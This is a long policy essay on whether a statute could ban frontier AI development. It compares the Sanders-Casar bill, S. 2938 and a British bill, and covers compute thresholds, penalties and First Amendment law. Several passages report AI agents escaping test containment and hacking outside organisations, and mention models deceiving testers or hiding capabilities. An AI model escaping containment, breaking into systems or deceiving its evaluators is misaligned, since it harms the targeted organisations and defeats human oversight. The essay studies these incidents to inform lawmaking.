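# Can a simple statute stop frontier AI development? Legal bans in the United States and Europe compared

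## What a statutory ban is, and how laws are made and enforced in the United States and Europe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time, which a few companies build with very large amounts of computing power. A statutory ban would make it illegal to build such models, or some class of them, through a law passed by a legislature rather than an agency rule or a presidential order. Events in 2026 made it a practical question whether a short, plain law of this kind could stop frontier AI development, and whether it would fare differently in the United States and Europe. In July the public learned that over a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment in a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).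 On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Five days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill with the same aim. The British government opposes Sobel's bill, but on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

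### Four legal tools

Legislators who want to restrain a technology have four main tools, and AI bills often mix them.

A direct prohibition forbids an activity outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, states that no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligence.

Approval regulation forbids an activity until a public body licenses it, which is how most countries treat new medicines. The Sanders-Casar bill also partly takes this approach. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office described a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, however,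 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners.

A disclosure duty leaves the activity legal but requires the company to report on it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of catastrophe (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

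Liability after harm leaves the company free to act but makes it pay for any harm that results. SB 1047 also included a form of this liability. Developers would have owed a duty of reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the attorney general could have sued those who breached it. In Britain the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is asking whether AI systems and models should count as "products" under a 1987 consumer law that lets injured people claim without proving fault. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the deadline for replies.

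The choice depends largely on which harms one fears. Liability suits harms that a court can measure and a company can pay for. It offers little to someone who thinks an AI system might permanently escape human control, because a claim for damages requires a working court and a solvent defendant. Campaigners against superintelligence therefore want the law to apply before the system exists.

### What makes a statute simple

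A statutory ban is simple if its text is short, it forbids one act, and it needs no agency to put it into effect. A hypothetical example is: "No person shall train an AI model with more than 10^27 operations of computing; penalty, up to ten years in prison." This ban is self-executing, so prosecutors could bring a charge the day after it took effect, and a court would decide whether the facts fit the statute. Alternatively, the legislature can state a goal and leave an agency or a minister to write the details.

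Neither of the 2026 bills is simple by this test. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a cabinet-level agency, with an expert advisory board, to monitor models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and enforce the prohibition. The campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of the British proposal, also combines its prohibition with "monitoring and control powers".

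The British Parliament debated the two forms twice in March 2026, on smaller questions. De Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism* that the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or one whose supplier has not assessed that risk. The minister, Lord Hanson, objected that the offence would catch people who had neither intent nor knowledge. He preferred to give the government a broad power to amend existing online safety law, because "there is no stable technological line" between one kind of chatbot and another. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the offence, replied that the government's version "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". Peers passed both proposals. In the Commons, according to The News International's *UK parliament rejects immediate social media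 ban for children under-16s*, MPs rejected a flat ban on social media for children under 16 after a minister urged them to let the science secretary decide on restrictions instead.

Kidron's complaint is fair, since a power protects nobody if a minister never uses it. But the lack of a clear line, which Hanson points out, is a worse problem for frontier AI than for chatbots. To enforce a ban on a class of models, prosecutors have to know which models belong to the class, and companies keep changing how they build them.

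### The stages a law could forbid

A frontier model begins with chips, specialised processors that developers buy or rent in huge numbers. Data centres house the chips and supply them with power. The developer then trains the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across nearly the whole internet. In post-training, the developer reshapes its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The developer then tests the model, may use it internally, and finally releases it, either as an online service or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms make them. Having so few firms to monitor should make a ban easier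 to enforce.

A law could intervene at any of these points. Governments usually restrict chips through export controls, which Sanders and Casar list among the ways to keep other countries from building superintelligence. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier Sanders bill, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training as well as block deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Acting early is more reliable, but a halt on data centres would hold back harmless AI services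 along with dangerous ones. Acting late allows more precision but may fail to contain a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably recall published weights once people have copied them.

Training runs seem a natural target for a simple ban because their operations can be counted, but a legal threshold based on that count can quickly fail to cover capable models. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that shortly after the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

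People can also dispute what counts toward the total, such as the computing used to produce artificial training data or the part of a failed run that the developer had to repeat. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to place legal duties on companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. That works better for regulation than for prohibition, because a law can require a firm to report based on its spending alone, while a crime still requires a forbidden act.

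### How a bill becomes law

An American ban would almost certainly have to come from Congress. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. AEI's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024) argued that hardly anyone had asked which law would permit such a moratorium. The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers share safety test results, but AEI found that neither the act nor the president's emergency powers clearly provided for stopping a company's own AI work.

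In Congress, a bill must get out of committee, where most bills fail, and then pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical words. The House decides by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate open until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Certain budget bills are exempt from that rule, but a criminal prohibition has too little to do with spending or revenue to qualify. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Once the bill is law, a company it harms can ask the federal courts to strike it down. States can also pass their own laws, as California tried to do with SB 1047, but Congress can displace them, which lawyers call preemption.

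In the European Union, normally only the Commission, its executive, can propose legislation, so a member of the European Parliament who wants a ban cannot introduce one as Sanders did. If the Commission proposes a ban, the Parliament has to agree on a text with the Council, where national governments vote. The Council usually needs the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Once adopted, a regulation such as the AI Act applies in all 27 countries without votes in their parliaments, and people can rely on it in national courts, which is known as direct effect. National authorities do most of the enforcement, although the Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models.

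The EU can direct its members to create an offence punishable by prison, but national parliaments have to write it into their own law and national courts have to try the cases. A European ban with prison terms would therefore need one EU law followed by many national ones.

Britain, which left the EU in 2020, shows how few obstacles a law can face in a parliamentary state. The government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons. The Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them, and no court can strike down an Act of Parliament. A bill's passage therefore depends almost entirely on the government's support, which Sobel's bill lacks. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to back it, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers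 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Private members' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance of getting far beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

The table compares the veto points, meaning the stages or institutions whose refusal is enough to stop a law.

| Stage | United States | European Union | Britain |
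|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any member of Congress; committees can bury it | The Commission, almost alone | Any member, but the government controls most of the timetable |
| First chamber | House: simple majority | Parliament: majority | Commons: majority, normally the government's |
| Second chamber | Senate: 60 votes to end debate | Council: 55% of states with 65% of the population | Lords: can delay only |
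| Executive | President can veto | No veto after adoption | No veto in practice |
| Courts | Can strike the law down | Court of Justice can annul it | Cannot strike down an Act |

Individual EU members fall between the last two columns. Many have parliamentary governments like Britain's, but EU law takes precedence over their statutes, and countries such as Germany and France also have constitutional courts.

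Britain faces the fewest obstacles to enacting a ban, but a British ban would reach less of the industry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Those firms lie outside British jurisdiction. An American ban would reach far more of the industry, but it would have to pass the Senate.

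### When a company obeys

Economists have a standard way of asking whether a law will change behaviour, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. A rational firm complies when

p × F > G,

where p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the firm gains by breaking the law.

A hypothetical company could earn $10 billion by secretly training a forbidden model. The fine is $20 billion, and the chance of detection and punishment is one in five. The expected penalty is therefore $4 billion, so the company goes ahead. To deter it, the state would have to raise the chance above one half or the fine above $50 billion.

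Fines in real bills can be far smaller. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a US Senate bill, would create a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI. LegisLetter's guide to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists a penalty of at least $1 million per day of violation. At that minimum, a full year of violation would cost the invented company $365 million, less than 4% of its gain, even if detection were certain. A legislature also cannot raise fines without limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

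Prison terms avoid that ceiling. The Sanders-Casar bill would expose individuals to up to 20 years in prison, and companies to what its sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Shareholders can absorb a fine, but executives have to serve their own sentences. The threat of prison can also raise p. A large training run needs many engineers, who would all face the same risk, and any one of them could go to the authorities, provided the law protects people who do. The Commons committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it found in Britain.

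A shutdown order reduces G instead. Suppose the chance of detection in the example rises to 40%. With the fine alone, the company expects to lose $8 billion and gain $10 billion, so it still breaks the law. If the authorities also close the project whenever they find it, the company keeps its $10 billion only 60% of the time. Its expected gain falls to $6 billion, less than the expected fine, so it complies. This works only if the order comes before the company has made its money and before anyone has copied the weights.

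Sobel has proposed such a power for Britain in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister switch off data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse using it, and they could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government has since rejected the idea, Mondaq reported.

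The formula is a rough guide. Large companies have auditors, lenders and suppliers who dislike illegality, and many obey laws they could profitably break. But G is whatever the executives believe it to be. If they believe the first superintelligence will be worth trillions, or that a rival is about to build it, no plausible fine will outweigh G.

A self-executing ban is weak here because it does little to raise p, and prosecutors can only charge violations they know about. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has the expertise to examine unreleased models but depends on developers for access. Even developers can be slow to notice what is happening on their own machines. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. A legislature could keep the ban to a single sentence and fund inspectors separately, but it would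 still have to build an agency.

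## The draft bans: what their texts would prohibit

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban AI systems with traits that could lead to it, and pause the training of very large models. The last two restrictions would do the most to stop frontier AI development, because they apply to systems that companies are building now.

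### The Sanders-Casar bill

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes two tests for superintelligence, and a system need only meet one. The first is whether it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is whether it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors narrowed the first test within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The later announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across "most domains". A model that only equalled a competent lawyer, programmer and doctor might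 have met the earlier test but would probably fail the new one.

The second restriction is much broader. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first, quoted by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

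A system with even one prohibited trait would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The ban on funding would apply to investors, and the ban on possession would apply to anyone who has downloaded the published weights of such a system. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system. This rule may matter most, since a company could otherwise keep a powerful model to itself and use it to design the next one.

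The third restriction, the pause, covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, with no fixed end date. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that regulators would have full access to a company's systems, staff and facilities. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*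 (2026). For large models without a forbidden trait, the bill would therefore replace a temporary ban with a requirement for approval.

The sponsors modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The prison terms would apply to company decision-makers and to individuals acting on their own. The "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The government could also seize a violator's intellectual property and other assets connected with the offence, and destroy the technology.

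To justify the bans, the sponsors point to a series of escapes that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from outside testers' environments and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. Bernie Sanders's Senate office also quotes promises that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025 to stop developing systems they could not operate safely, and a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. The office complains that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them.

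The incidents are good evidence that leading developers cannot reliably contain their models during tests. That supports some kind of binding law, but it does not by itself favour a ban over strict rules for testing. A compulsory containment standard might have prevented Meta's mistake. The case for a ban also depends on the prediction that a more capable model could escape irreversibly.

### Today's models and the precursor clause

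Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors say in their announcement that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are traits listed in the bill. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill sets no minimum for how much research a model must "automate".

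Casar told reporters that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and Tom's Guide also concluded that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That may be true of weaker models. A company might also remove a strong model's forbidden traits, a process the new department is supposed to supervise. But a model that could no longer do AI research would be a much worse product, because doing that research mostly takes the same skills in programming, reasoning and running experiments that customers pay for.

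Schlangen has the stronger argument, but anyone who wants the law to stop frontier development has reason to welcome the clause's breadth. If the bill banned only superintelligence, companies could continue their current work until the last step, and they would be the first to judge how close that step was.

The phrase "could lead to" is harder to defend. Better memory or a cheaper way of training could lead to superintelligence. The list of six traits limits the phrase only if courts treat the list as complete. If they treat it as a set of examples, prosecutors could propose a seventh. Whether courts would uphold such an open-ended criminal provision is a constitutional question, but Congress could easily fix the drafting problem by deleting the general phrase and keeping the list.

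Supporters can reply that legislatures often ban the ingredients of dangerous things as well as the things themselves. American drug law punishes people who possess certain chemicals in order to make illegal drugs, and the federal chemical weapons statute covers toxic chemicals and their precursors. These laws depend on purpose, so the same chemical is legal in a factory that makes fertiliser or medicine. A purpose test does not transfer easily to AI. A company that automates AI research may only want a better product, while the danger, according to the sponsors, comes from what the resulting system does, regardless of its makers' intentions.

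The bill punishes recklessness as well as intent. Hardly anyone sets out to build a machine that will disempower humanity, so a law that required intent would convict almost nobody. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. Schlangen objects that the lower standard exposes company leaders to prison for something they did not mean to do.

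The objection has more force for some traits than for others. Several companies openly aim to automate AI research, so prosecutors would hardly need the recklessness standard for that trait. By contrast, developers do not want their models to deceive them, but they know that training sometimes produces deceptive behaviour. An executive who approved a training run with that knowledge could face prosecution if the model turned out to be deceptive, even if the company had tried hard to prevent it. A clause protecting developers who followed approved precautions would remove much of the unfairness, but it would require someone to approve the precautions first.

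Other critics accept the need for regulation but object to the ban's permanence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he is open to a pause of several years. He nevertheless opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI abilities.

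Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI policy. Aguirre would let developers build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only if they could show an independent authority, with high assurance, that the systems were under sufficient control. This rule would stop the same work as the ban unless a developer could show this, in which case the authority could let that developer proceed without a new act of Congress. Companies would therefore have a reason to invest in safety research.

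The choice between the two depends on how much one trusts the authority. An authority under pressure from industry might accept weak evidence, whereas a ban stays in force until Congress repeals it. Some people in the industry support a ban, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself, he endorsed a ban and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

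### Three other proposals

Casar has since suggested a shorter bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. He had stressed this part of the larger bill in September, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

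A skinny bill would come closer to a simple statute because it would forbid one activity and might need no new department. But when the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Defining it will be difficult because AI already takes part in AI research to varying degrees. In one company, a model might write code that engineers check line by line. In another, it might choose the experiments, run them and train its successor while people read a weekly report. Most people would call only the second case recursive self-improvement, and a company can move from the first to the second in small steps.

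The bill could instead require humans to approve certain decisions, such as starting a large training run or changing a model's training goals. Inspectors could check for a named person's approval far more easily than they could measure how much of the research a model had done. But a tired manager could approve everything the model proposed, and the company would then comply with the law even though the AI was really making the decisions.

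Sobel's British bill targets superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links it and the American bill to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. An MP can introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill with only a title and supply the clauses later, so ControlAI's draft is the fuller guide to what supporters want. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

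One part of a ban would be easier to draft in Britain, because Acts of Parliament often let ministers set or update technical definitions through regulations, which Parliament can reject but usually accepts. A British ban could therefore state its aim in the Act and leave the measurable limit to a minister. This would make the limit easy to keep up to date, but also easy for a later minister to relax to attract AI companies.

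Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a much milder bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. According to the text in the policy database AGORA, it applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting those duties. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that had done badly in every test.

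It also defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment does not cover internal use. The duty to cooperate with testers begins as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run, but a company could still use a dangerous model to speed up its own research indefinitely, which is the situation Casar most wants to prevent.

S. 2938 defines superintelligence more strictly in one respect than Sanders and Casar do, because a system must have all three listed characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed humans across most domains, and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Meeting this definition triggers no prohibition. Officials would use the definition when advising Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and how to respond, with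 nationalisation among the options.

Loose wording does less harm in a bill of this kind. S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include a system merely operating beyond the scope its designers intended, which describes a great deal of faulty software. That wording is acceptable as an instruction to testers about what to record, but it would be absurd as the definition of a crime. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists the bill's last action as its referral to committee in September 2025.

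### Outcome, capability or compute

The drafts use three kinds of definition for the system they restrict. An outcome definition describes what the system could bring about, such as the disempowerment of humanity. It covers the harm people fear, and companies cannot avoid it by changing how they build models. But it is hard to prove that a system meets the definition. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, and if one did, there might be no court left to hear the case. Before then, prosecutors would have to rely on experts who disagree deeply. An outcome definition can state a law's purpose, but it gives engineers little idea of what is forbidden.

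A capability definition classifies a system by what it can do in tests. It is more practical, because developers already test their models on many tasks. But whether a model beats humans in "most domains" depends on who draws up the list of tasks. Suppose a model beats human experts at 90% of desk-based tasks and at no manual ones. On a list of 100 tasks, 60 of them desk-based, it wins 54 and counts as superintelligence. If only 50 of the 100 are desk-based, it wins 45 and remains legal.

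The statute would also need to specify which humans it means, since beating an average adult at medical diagnosis is much easier than beating the best specialist in each field. Test results also vary with the tools and computing time that testers allow, so a model can pass a threshold months after its release because somebody has found a better way to use it. A model capable of deception might also deliberately do badly on tests, and S. 2938 lists hiding true capabilities as a form of "scheming behavior".

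A developer could also break a ban on development without knowing it, because testers can examine a model only once it is at least partly trained. Narrower capabilities are easier to handle, because a developer can test at intervals during training whether a model helps people design a pathogen or breaks into a computer network, and stop if it does. The listed traits are therefore a better basis for a ban than a comparison with human intelligence in general.

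A compute definition avoids most of this. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins, and the company's bills and chip records leave evidence afterwards. The estimate comes from a simple formula. A model reads text in fragments called tokens. For each token, predicting what comes next takes about two operations per parameter, which is another name for a weight. Working out how to correct them takes about four more. The total is therefore

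operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the Sanders-Casar threshold but only about a third of S. 2938's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released for download in July 2024, is about this size. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, and there are almost certainly many more now. The pause would therefore apply to models of a kind that many developers already know how to build.

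Even a numerical threshold needs careful drafting. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, then uses it as the starting point for a second run of the same size. Each run is below the Sanders-Casar threshold, but together they exceed it, at 1.8 × 10^25. The law has to state that such runs count as one. S. 2938 has a similar ambiguity. It covers systems "trained using" a certain quantity of computing power, but it defines computing power to include the resources used to validate, deploy and run models. A company near the threshold could reasonably be unsure which of these resources to count.

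### How a compute threshold ages

The more serious weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). A company could then stay just below a threshold of 10^25 operations and legally train a model with an ability that needed 10^26 when the law passed.

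A threefold yearly improvement is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024 researchers led by Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations on the day a ban begins. The figures are in units of 10^25 operations, so anything below 1 is under the Sanders-Casar threshold.

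| Years after the ban begins | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.93 |

On these figures, a fixed threshold would delay that ability by between one and a half and four years. The estimate uses data up to 2023 and mostly covers the first stage of training. It leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so the true delay may be shorter. The delay could also be longer, because a ban might itself slow improvements in efficiency. Researchers often confirm that a new method works by trying it at full scale, which would be illegal. But they could still experiment with small models, and a pause would give them a strong reason to look for ways to train with less compute.

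Congress could write the decline into the statute by lowering the threshold threefold every year. A threshold that started at 10^25 operations would fall to about 3 × 10^23, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, in a little over three years. A training run of that size would by then be far cheaper than in 2020, and universities and small companies could afford it. The law, which at first restrained only a few giant firms, would then cover thousands of organisations, most of them doing harmless work.

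Supporters of regulation would prefer to let an agency adjust the threshold as evidence comes in, but this may achieve little if legislators are reluctant to give up control. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, so an update would face nearly the same obstacles as a new law. An agency that didn't need this approval could act within weeks, but officials would then decide where a serious crime begins, and the statute would no longer be self-executing in any useful sense.

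A fixed compute threshold is still the best choice for a short emergency law. Companies would know immediately what they had to stop, and prosecutors would not have to prove anything about intelligence. The law should expire after about two years, so that Congress has to replace it before the threshold stops working. A permanent ban based on the threshold would lose its effect while appearing to remain in force.

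### Restricting companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies according to their spending on AI research addresses several of these problems. A firm could not avoid regulation by splitting a training run or shifting computing from training to running models, because its whole research budget would count. Regulators could also examine conduct they could not detect by examining a single model, such as how the firm guards its weights and what it lets AI do in its own laboratories. The law would not cover small developers.

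The Sanders-Casar charter already works partly in this way. It applies to the company, opens the whole organisation to inspectors, and can be lost. But the trigger for bringing a company into the system is still a model above 10^25 operations. If Congress used research spending as the trigger instead, a firm would remain under supervision even after it learned to build powerful models with less computing.

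Spending thresholds become outdated too. As a dangerous ability gets cheaper, a firm below the threshold will eventually be able to afford it, and a small group can build on a published model that someone else paid to develop. The bill would therefore still need its separate penalties for individuals outside the chartered companies. A workable ban would probably combine the methods: a charter for every company with a large research budget, a temporary compute limit on all of them, and a permanent prohibition on a few traits that testers can check. That would be a reasonable law, but Congress could not write it in one sentence, and it would need inspectors from the first day.

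## What the United States Constitution and administrative law allow

A company that Congress ordered to stop training its next model would probably sue within days. No American court has ruled on a ban on AI training, so predictions must rest on cases about encryption software, 3D-printed guns and the hydrogen bomb. Based on those cases, Congress could probably forbid very large training runs, but it would have much more trouble forbidding researchers to publish their work. A president acting without Congress can hinder a particular company but has no clear power to impose a general ban.

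Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, give the fullest analysis in *Governing AI R&D*. They conclude that courts would probably accept approval regulation but would often reject a scheme for classifying AI research as secret. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team calls Mark's analysis a starting point and says the subject is outside the team's expertise.

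### Code, weights and outputs as speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. If training a model is not speech, Congress needs only a rational reason to ban it, and judges nearly always find one. Mark and Scher see no separate constitutional right to technological innovation. A developer's lawyers would therefore start by arguing that software is speech.

Their best-known precedent dates from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1999), a federal appeals court held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected expression. It did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that a machine runs.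 The decision is not binding today because the court withdrew it for a rehearing, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was partly speech but still upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted the program's function.

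An appeals court ruling in February 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, made it harder to claim First Amendment protection for code. The law journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* recounts that New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute code for printing guns to people who are not licensed manufacturers. In an opinion by Judge Krause, the court accepted that code can be speech but found that the company had not shown its own code to be expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected automatically or only if it shows further signs of expression.

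Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected, since engineers write and read them and study them in graduate courses. They think the weights are probably not protected, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and because the weights instruct a machine, as object code does.

That seems right for the numbers themselves, but a developer could argue that the finished model produces speech, so a ban on making the model suppresses that speech. The policy scholar John Villasenor, whom AEI quotes, sees a "good (though untested) argument" for a right to train a large model on lawfully gathered data.

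Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's objectives. Lyons (2026) also concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected. The law professor Peter Salib has argued that AI outputs are not protected speech. Mark and Scher take a middle position, arguing that a person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is speaking through a tool, but that the model has no speech rights of its own.

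The first court to face the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that stage to hold that the words were speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *The Listener’s First Amendment* explains that the judge relied on a doubt Justice Barrett had raised in an earlier case, *Moody v. NetChoice*, about whether AI-generated content reflects anyone's editorial judgment. The parties settled after the ruling.

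Barthold has a good case against a law that censors chatbots. His argument is weaker against a ban on training larger models, because users would keep the models they already have. The claim about editorial choices would help a developer more, because developers make those choices during training.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

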